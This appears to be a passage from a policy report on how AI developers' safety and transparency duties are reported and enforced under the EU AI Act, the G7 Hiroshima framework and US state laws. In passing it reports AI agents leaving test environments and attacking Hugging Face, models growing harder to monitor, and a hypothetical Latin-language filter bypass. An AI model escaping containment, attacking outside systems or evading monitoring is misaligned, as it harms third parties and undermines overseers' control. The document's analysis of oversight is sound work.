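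Any deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident gives the most time to companies with the weakest monitoring. The DseWiki messages began on 11 May. If a developer in that position noticed nothing until 1 September, it could report on 6 September, almost four months after the messages began, and still be on time.

The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to tell users and downstream providers how to report incidents to them. But these methods mostly find incidents that someone else has already noticed. A developer has to monitor the agent itself to catch it misusing an obscure website. OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, but the Code's incident rules don't explicitly require such monitoring.

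Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to write standards, for itself and the rest of the industry, on when and how developers should report such incidents. These standards could be most useful for escapes that do no serious damage. If an agent leaves its test environment but is stopped before it reaches another company's systems, the escape counts as a near miss under the Code, and the AI Office may never hear of it.

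## The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary, and the OECD, which runs it, doesn't check whether organisations' answers are true. It publishes the answers online in full, whereas a company's Model Report goes to EU officials who must keep it confidential. The published responses include those of a Japanese phone company and a Korean preparatory school.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

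The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, and in December their digital ministers adopted a package that included the code of conduct. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, mention risk reduction, public reporting, content authentication and work on technical standards among the code's 11 actions. ("HAIP" is short for Hiroshima AI Process.)

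A company could endorse all 11 actions without carrying out any of them, so in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code, with the OECD's help. The OECD wrote a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. It launched the final version in February 2025. Organisations describe their own practices in the questionnaire, so it is monitoring only in a loose sense.

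The first version had 39 questions under seven themes.

| Theme | Questions | One of them, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you define or classify different types of AI risk? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How do you protect intellectual property, including copyrighted content? |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | Do you publish clear documents on your systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses? |
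| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | Do you share information about incidents with others, or publicly? |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How can users tell that they are dealing with an AI system? |
| Research and investment in AI safety | 4 | What are you doing to reduce AI's socio-economic and environmental risks? |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | Do you support education that helps people understand AI? |

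The themes don't match the 11 actions one to one. The first theme in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* draws on actions 1, 4, 6 and 10, so its questions range from testing models to using technical standards.

Content authentication is easier to trace from the code to a developer's answer. The code, which the seven G7 governments agreed, encourages it, and the reporting framework's fifth theme includes two questions about it. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first. Anthropic tells people who sign up for its chatbot, Claude, that they will be talking to an AI, and reminds them during conversations that it can make mistakes.

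### Filing a report

An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy), or in another jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues pointed out that these rules exclude organisations from 13 countries whose governments officially support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

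The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the pilot of the second version, describe the reporting procedure. The organisation answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it hasn't skipped a question and that its links work. They can ask for supporting information, which stays private, but they don't assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report without removing anything, so organisations must leave out anything confidential themselves.

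Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand", with their names and logos. The OECD states that a listing is not an endorsement of an organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certification that the organisation complies with the code.

The OECD can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate answers or acted differently from what it reported. The OECD doesn't check the answers, so someone else would probably have to find the problem first. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may give frontier developers a stronger reason to answer truthfully, since it could also cover answers to a voluntary questionnaire.

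The rule on updates is applied less strictly than it is written. The *Frequently Asked Questions* require a new report at least every 12 months and allow the OECD to remove organisations that miss the deadline, but the launch announcement for version 2.0 only "invited" organisations to update annually. By 30 November 2026, at least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new report on the OECD's public list, and their previous reports were still listed.

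### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It kept the seven themes but changed how organisations answer.

Many participants in the first round struggled with questions that didn't suit them. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Others were unsure what to describe. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of the first 25 reports and found that 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with information on particular models, and one mostly covered specific models. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* reports that participants asked for simpler forms and separate questions for different roles.

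Version 2.0 therefore distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, with a different set of questions for each. In the tenancy-law chatbot example, the AI company that trained the model would report as a model developer and the law firm in Lyon as an application developer. A firm that bought a finished chatbot would report as a deployer.

Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD article from November 2026, explains that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and also see how they carry it out. The written answers matter because a tick alone reveals very little. Version 1 included a yes-or-no question on whether organisations used incident reports to help identify risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI both answered "yes". Those answers are easy to compare, but they don't show which incidents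 either company studied or what it changed as a result.

The OECD also added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as using software or browsing websites. It simplified the form partly to attract small companies. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* calls the first year's 25 reports a modest result and says the OECD hoped smaller firms with fewer resources would now join.

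Simplifying the form probably won't do much to bring in the largest developers still missing from the framework. Meta has the staff to answer 39 questions, so the questionnaire's length is probably not why it hasn't taken part.

### Who has reported

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. Four more appeared in November. Nine of the 31 came from France, which had none in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. One of the nine was from RATP, the Paris public transport operator.

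More than 50 organisations had pledged to report when version 2.0 launched, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of those named had done so by the end of November. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others can still submit theirs. It has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report under version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
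|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, although it pledged one |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, although it pledged one |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Anthropic reported even though it wasn't on the May list of pledges. Google probably reported again too, because the OECD's 2026 list has an American entry with no company name, and the entry for Google's 2025 report also has no name.

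Meta and xAI also stayed wholly or partly outside the EU's Code of Practice, so the framework adds the least public information about the developers that have made the fewest voluntary commitments. No Chinese organisation reported in either year.

### Two answers to the same question

The first question in version 1 was how the organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it on 15 April 2025.

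OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is about 300 words long. OpenAI says a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them before further development. For its wider business, OpenAI sorts risks by type, judges how likely and serious they are, and then decides whether each is acceptable, needs to be reduced or is unacceptable. It also names eight areas it watches in AI systems, including privacy, bias and help with cyberattacks.

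Anthropic answers in one sentence, referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website. It answers most of the other questions the same way, but answers some in the report itself. For example, it explains there that it teaches all new employees about its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI's answer is more useful for comparison, but OpenAI doesn't explain how likely or how harmful a risk must be before it calls the risk unacceptable, which a reader would need to know to judge the system. Two companies could give the same answer and use very different thresholds.

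OpenAI's April 2025 answer puts a testable statement on record. In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, a journalist could have gone back to that answer and asked whether the safeguards were sufficient for development to continue. Anthropic's answer is harder to use in this way because it refers to the Transparency Hub, which Anthropic says elsewhere in its report that it updates with each model release. A reader who follows the reference in 2026 may not find what was there in April 2025.

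Anthropic could reply that it makes little sense to maintain two descriptions of the same policy. The current description is better for a customer choosing a model today, but yearly reports could show readers what the company has changed. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put the information in the report itself, even if they have to copy it from somewhere else.

The reports also differ in length. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than 10 employees, submitted nine pages. Bogen and colleagues conclude that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could easily explain more, sometimes give less detail than others and refer readers to documents they manage themselves.

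### What the OECD learned from the reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD by Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), analysed 20 of the first reports. Developers of highly capable models reported setting capability thresholds. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that supply other businesses mostly shared information through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks, and those that had were mainly larger firms running trials.

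The OECD also found that larger technology companies had more advanced methods of evaluating risk. Some of this difference may come from how the reports are written, since a company with a policy department can describe the same test more impressively than a start-up can. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes part of the wide variation between reports to the questionnaire's lack of structure.

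The OECD has so far published two articles about the 31 reports for version 2.0, with a full analysis to follow. The first article presents the reports as evidence of how organisations are "translating AI governance commitments into practice". The reports show how organisations describe their practice, but without checks the OECD can't tell how accurate those descriptions are.

The second article, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, appeared on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents.

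| What the 26 organisations report about agents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ways of identifying the risks | 20 | 77% |
| How agents fit into risk management over a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessments of the whole system, not just the model | 8 | 31% |

An assessment of the whole system includes the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other software it is connected to. These matter because an agent that can only draft emails is much less dangerous than one that runs on the same model and has the company's passwords. Some of the other 18 organisations may carry out such assessments without describing them. But since version 2.0 includes direct questions about agents, an omission is stronger evidence that an organisation does not carry them out than it would have been in 2025.

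The percentages can't be applied to the industry as a whole because the organisations chose to take part, and those with good practices to report had more reason to do so. But if even this group seldom reports assessing the whole system, the practice is unlikely to be more common among companies that didn't take part.

Yearly reports also go out of date quickly. The OECD lists Anthropic's latest report under the second quarter of 2026, so it probably doesn't cover the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July. The next report isn't due until mid-2027, though the OECD may request additional reports before then. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to major events, including serious incidents, instead of fixed dates.

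### The case for the framework, and its weaknesses

The framework provides public descriptions of many kinds of organisation in one format, which the laws mostly don't. Suppose the Porto company with the medical assistant is choosing between models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Without signing a contract or asking for a confidential file, it can read how OpenAI and Microsoft test their systems and handle incidents, but it will find no report from Mistral. It also won't learn from the reports how often either company's model recommends a wrong dose.

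The framework also reaches companies in countries without comparable laws, and companies that use AI but don't develop it. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* cites a mapping in which 80 per cent of version 2.0's questions touch on matters in the EU rules, so companies that already prepare documents for the EU can reuse much of the material.

Some of the benefit is internal. Participants told the OECD that answering the questions had clarified who was responsible for what and had made technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other. A company could get these benefits by filling in the questionnaire and keeping the answers to itself, so they don't show that publication is useful.

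The most serious weakness is that readers can't check the answers. Bogen and colleagues found few figures, such as error rates, in the first reports, and most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. For example, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 report that it evaluated advanced agents in real time through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training and testing. That doesn't prove the statement was false, because OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant agents in tests or only those that customers use. It would be difficult to remove a company from the list over a statement this broad.

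Defenders of the framework can fairly reply that it was designed to spread good practice and make approaches comparable, not to serve as an audit, and that companies might leave if every answer exposed them to an investigation. Bogen and colleagues propose a modest step between self-reporting and a mandatory audit, in which organisations would state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. Audits would remain voluntary, but readers could see which organisations had paid for one.

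Companies also have few reasons to take part. Bogen and colleagues report that 17 organisations helped develop the framework through a task force, but that fewer than half submitted a report in the first round. A good report may improve a company's reputation, but only if readers can tell it apart from a weak one.

Participants nevertheless strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, which they feared would punish honesty. This concern is valid as long as nobody checks the answers, because a company that admitted it had no way to detect misuse by employees would rank below one that falsely claimed to have one. But the problem is the unverified answers more than the ranking, and it already affects any customer who compares two reports. Companies with weak practices also have an obvious interest in preventing comparison.

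The framework isn't well known either. Bogen and colleagues surveyed the AI community and received 110 responses. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness across the community is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and professional chat groups, where people who follow AI policy are easier to find.

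(Bogen and colleagues wrote their review for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the writers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The review states that donations didn't influence its findings, which are in any case fairly critical of large developers.)

Their main suggestion for attracting more companies is that governments and large customers consider the reports when awarding contracts or funding. That would give a company like Mistral a commercial reason to keep its pledge. It would also give every company a stronger reason to exaggerate, so a government that adopted the idea would need to check at least the answers its decision depended on.

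## How the duties are enforced

The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and make it withdraw a model from the EU market. As of early December 2026, the Commission's only publicly known enforcement was sending written questions. In California and New York, the attorney general has to sue to enforce the duties. No one is specifically responsible for enforcing purely voluntary promises, but a company that breaks one may still violate general laws against deception.

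### Questions and tests

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model goes on sale in September 2027, and its developer claims in the Model Report that filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests. In November, researchers show that most such requests get through if the user writes them in Latin.

The AI Office would probably start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. The office held such dialogues throughout the year before it had those powers.

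The first formal step is usually a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Here it might ask for the full results of the filter tests, including which languages the developer tried. The developer's lawyers can write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for any mistakes in it.

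The AI Office can also test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the provider's answers don't establish whether it complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. For a systemic risk, the office doesn't have to send questions first, and it may act on an alert from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what access testers can get. They may use the model through an API (the connection through which other software sends it text), read its source code, obtain its weights, access the infrastructure it runs on, or inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and more if the evaluation needs it. It can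 also set a minimum connection speed so the developer can't hinder the tests with a slow connection.

The Commission may require the developer to stop logging what the testers do, so that the developer can't read the test questions and train the model to pass them. In the Latin case, the testers would want to repeat the researchers' attack with the filters on, then turn the filters off to find out how much harm the model could do once somebody got past them.

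Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to grant this kind of access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026, OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had not given the Commission access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

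The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't disqualify an expert automatically, but considering them could rule out some of the people best qualified for the work. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have agreements with OpenAI that give them access to unreleased models, and those agreements would count against them even in an evaluation of a competitor's model. The Commission could still choose METR. The provider could then object, but the Commission may end an appointment on that ground only if the provider's evidence is unequivocal.

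### Orders and fines

*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" measures from a provider. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The conditions differ between these measures. The Commission can request steps to comply with Article 53, such as publishing a missing training-content summary, without testing anything. It can request better safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated cause for concern. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the most drastic measure, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", as every measure must be. In the Latin case, the researchers' findings alone wouldn't let the Commission request a better filter. It would have to run its own evaluation, or else argue that restricting the model was necessary in the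 meantime.

During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the developer could avoid an order by offering to fix the filters. The Commission can make that commitment binding and declare the matter closed. If the developer breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen any closed proceedings.

Providers can face fines if they intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, withhold information, give misleading answers, refuse access to a model, or ignore a requested measure. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

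| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Highest possible fine | Highest fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for start-ups. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a small company that files an incomplete form is unlikely to pay close to €15 million.

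### The company's defence

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. Twenty-one days is short for a dispute about how to test a model, but the company can ask for more time and will usually have known about the investigation for months.

The developer can also see the Commission's file, but only part of it directly. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other firms' business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted if they agree not to share its contents, even with the developer. Suppose the Commission argues that the developer's filters are worse than the state of the art and cites a competitor's confidential test results. The developer's own engineers,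 who know the filters best, couldn't check the comparison and would have to rely on an outside expert who can't discuss the results with them.

A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel it, reduce it or increase it.

All this takes time, and the Code lets a company submit its Model Report on the day of release. The implementing regulation therefore gives the Commission a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on a first look at the evidence. It can stop a company from putting a model on the market.

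A company might dispute whether the power to order interim measures is valid. The regulation rests on Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, which authorise the Commission to set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. Neither article mentions interim measures. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to show that the company had broken another rule.

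The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a developer published its training-content summary six months late, on 1 September 2027, the period would run from about that day, when the breach ended, until September 2032. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, so a request for information in June 2030 would extend it to June 2035. The limit would be September 2037, not counting any time the case is in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

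These rules leave unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for a breach that ended before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. A company that reported one of the July incidents late, but before the end of July, could argue that the Commission had no power to fine it at the time.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code of Practice doesn't add to the grounds for a fine. A signatory that takes 20 days to answer a downstream provider, instead of the Code's 14, has broken a commitment but not necessarily the Act. To fine it, the Commission would have to show that the delay left the downstream provider without information that Article 53 guarantees. The missed deadline would be good evidence, but the signatory could argue that it had supplied everything important at the start.

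The main benefit for signatories is predictability. The Commission promised in its July 2025 guidelines to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so they know roughly what the AI Office will check and don't have to justify the Code's approach from scratch.

The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that kept nearly all its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine. If a company publicized its signature and then ignored the Code, the Commission might treat the signature as a reason for a higher fine.

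Meta has not signed the Code, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties. xAI has to do the same for documentation and copyright. According to the guidelines, such companies should report their measures to the AI Office and could do so with a "gap analysis", which compares what the company does with what the Code requires. For example, the Code gives signatories five days to report a theft of model weights. Meta could show the AI Office an internal procedure with a seven-day limit and explain why seven days still counts as "without undue delay". It would also have to explain which thefts it considers serious incidents.

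A gap analysis measures companies against the Code even if they rejected it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters "another way". This expectation goes slightly further than the Act, which requires compliance with its own articles, not the Code's chapters. A non-signatory may still choose a very different method, but it has to persuade officials who are most familiar with the Code's method.

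The guidelines warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. A company that doesn't sign because it wants to protect its trade secrets may therefore end up disclosing more of them to the AI Office.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also placed the requests in that week, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) quoted a spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late. That day was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions that the technology commissioner,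 Henna Virkkunen, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq's date may come from her post.

Companies had to answer the requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. For certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Act distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request of this kind, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction, but a company that had taken "simple" to mean "optional" might argue that it wasn't negligent.

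The requests covered safety (including how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release) as well as copyright and training-content summaries. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, which had published no detailed summary and hadn't taken part in the informal dialogues. Borak and Boursorama give the same figure for all recipients. The Commission hasn't published a list, so the number of companies that received the safety questions is unknown.

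In October, Virkkunen confirmed that recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the requests as the start of an investigation but mentions no other formal step. In November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possibility.

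By then both companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. ECO reports that on Friday 6 November the office sent them further questions about the incidents of recent months, including which models had caused them. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the recent incidents, because a company can't reliably report what its models do if it can't monitor them.

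No formal proceedings or fine had become public by early December. Caution makes sense, because four months is a short time and a quick fine would invite a court case over whether the Act covers models in testing. The organisations behind November's open letter to EU leaders want the Commission to be ready to go further if the answers are poor, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

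The AI Office may not have enough people to do that often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its estimate is unlikely to be too low. But even with outside experts, 36 people would struggle to read the answers from more than 30 companies and test several advanced models at the same time.

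### Complaints and whistleblowers

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also lets companies that build on a model report its provider for breaking Articles 53 to 55. A complaint doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it can lead to a request for information. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the company that complained.

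If the developer refuses to give the Porto company any error rates for medical questions in Portuguese, the company can complain to the Commission. It fills in a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, describes what it asked for and attaches the refusal. It can write in Portuguese but can't complain anonymously. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but a developer that has just refused an unusual request will probably guess who complained. If the Porto company depends on that developer's model, it may decide not to complain.

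The novelist has no obvious way to complain if she thinks a training-content summary leaves out a large dataset. She can't use the downstream providers' form because she doesn't build anything on the model. The AI Office also has a general complaint tool, but 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as a way to report providers of AI systems, such as chatbots, while the duty to publish the summary falls on the model's provider. She can still write to the AI Office, but she has none of the complainant's rights in the procedure.

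Employees and others who work with providers can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. Their reports may be the Commission's best source on what outsiders can't observe, such as whether a company skipped a test it claims to have run.

Many of the people with such knowledge work in California, where SB 53 offers some protection. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee every month what they are doing about the report.

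The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a falsified test while working on something else may fall outside it. It also covers only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, which leaves out the AI Office. If a safety researcher in San Francisco told the AI Office that a Model Report was false and her employer dismissed her, she would have to rely on other laws unless she had also told the attorney general.

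### The American states

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. The attorney general can sue a company for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, or violating its own framework. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, even though smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

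For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.0025 per cent of that revenue. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If a company commits to weekly checks in its framework and misses 20 of them, the maximum is $1 million if the court counts one violation and $20 million if it counts 20. Even $20 million is far less than the €1.2 billion that the Commission could demand from a company of similar size.

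In New York, a company's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and the maximum rises to $3 million after that. In Illinois, the auditors' reports will at least give the attorney general some evidence written by someone other than the developer.

One of the first public accusations under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law. It said the framework required safeguards against a High model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a High model that could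 also work independently for long periods. It said it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint produced no public answer about who was right.

The dispute shows a difficulty with binding companies to documents they write themselves. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they also tend to interpret an unclear penalty provision in favour of the accused, which would favour OpenAI. The law's good-faith exception doesn't settle the dispute, because it protects only statements. If OpenAI honestly believed its own reading, it could probably say publicly that it had followed the framework without making a banned false statement, but it could still have broken the framework.

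According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that several American states were already investigating AI incidents, but she didn't name the states or the laws involved. State attorneys general can also use consumer-protection law, so these investigations may not concern the new AI statutes.

### When there is only a promise

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The ban also covers statements in documents that the law doesn't require, so it can apply to a voluntary safety policy, a system card or an answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire.

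How far deception law reaches depends on the wording of a company's statement. "Outside experts tested this model before release" is a factual claim, and it is false if no outside expert tested the model. "We aim to have outside experts test our models" is much safer for the company, because it could have aimed to do so and failed. A company can also abandon a policy openly. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it published the revised policy, so anyone alleging deception would have to show that the old pledge was misleading when Anthropic made it.

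The Federal Trade Commission would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. That seems easy for a claim that a chatbot keeps medical questions private, but it is harder for a claim about weapons tests, since few people choose a chatbot on that basis. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

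A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Opening an inquiry does not mean the FTC has found that either company deceived anyone.

European consumer law is more specific about codes of conduct. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that breaks a code it tells consumers it follows can be found to have misled them, if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach could affect what they buy. The Hiroshima code would be hard to enforce this way because its actions are too general. A consumer authority could more easily pursue a signatory of the Code of Practice that advertised its signature to consumers and then ignored a fixed deadline,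 but it would still have to explain why the deadline mattered to customers.

Where no law applies, the remaining means of enforcement is damage to a company's reputation. This works best when outsiders can see the breach and customers can switch to a competitor. It can also discourage companies from being honest about risks. Virkkunen told journalists in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, and that such warnings might be marketing. A company that expects this response to a frank risk assessment has a reason to write a less candid one.

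Training-content summaries allow a rough comparison of the effects of reputational pressure and legal enforcement. Researchers spent months criticising OpenAI for publishing no full summaries, but the company published its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 only in the last week before the Commission could impose fines.

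## Where the duties overlap and where they conflict

A company that releases one model in Europe and the United States may have to produce more than a dozen documents. It has to write only a few from scratch, and many of the others are extracts, summaries or redacted copies.

### One release in full

Suppose a software company in San Francisco with 2026 revenue of $2 billion plans to train its first frontier model. It finalises the training plan on 1 March 2027 and starts a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 April. On 1 September it releases the closed model and a chatbot built on it in the EU, California and New York. The company has signed the whole Code of Practice and takes part in the Hiroshima reporting framework.

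| Document | Who reads it | Latest date | Must the company publish it? | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of training compute | European Commission | 15 March 2027 | No | Nothing yet |
| EU safety framework | AI Office | 19 April | A summary, only where it helps to reduce risk | Nothing yet |
| State safety frameworks | The public | 1 April | Yes, with redactions | The EU framework; one text can serve both states |
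| EU technical file | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready by 1 September | No | The compute estimate, updated |
| EU documentation for downstream providers | Companies that build on the model | 1 September | No | Much of the technical file |
| EU copyright policy | The company's staff; AI Office if it asks | 1 September | No, but the Code encourages a summary | Nothing |
| EU training-content summary | The public | 1 September | Yes | The technical file's data section |
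| California's training-data disclosure (AB 2013) | The public | 1 September | Yes | Much of the EU summary |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | 1 September | A summary, only where it helps to reduce risk | The technical file, for the model's design and training |
| State transparency reports | The public | 1 September | Yes, with redactions | A summary of the Model Report; one text can serve both states |
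| State summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT | Normally every three months | No | One text can serve both states |
| New York ownership statement | DIGIT | At registration, then at least every two years | No | Nothing |
| Hiroshima report | The public | Not tied to the release; yearly | Yes, in full | Parts of the framework and the public reports |

The company must also report incidents. If it also offers the model in Illinois, it will need to meet that state's framework rules and, from 2028, hire an auditor.

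The company saves the most work by writing the fullest version of each document first. It can write the framework for the AI Office, then remove trade secrets and security details from the version for the states. It can summarise the Model Report in a system card, which serves as the transparency report in both states. One inventory of datasets can supply the technical file and both public summaries of training data, although California requires a few extra details.

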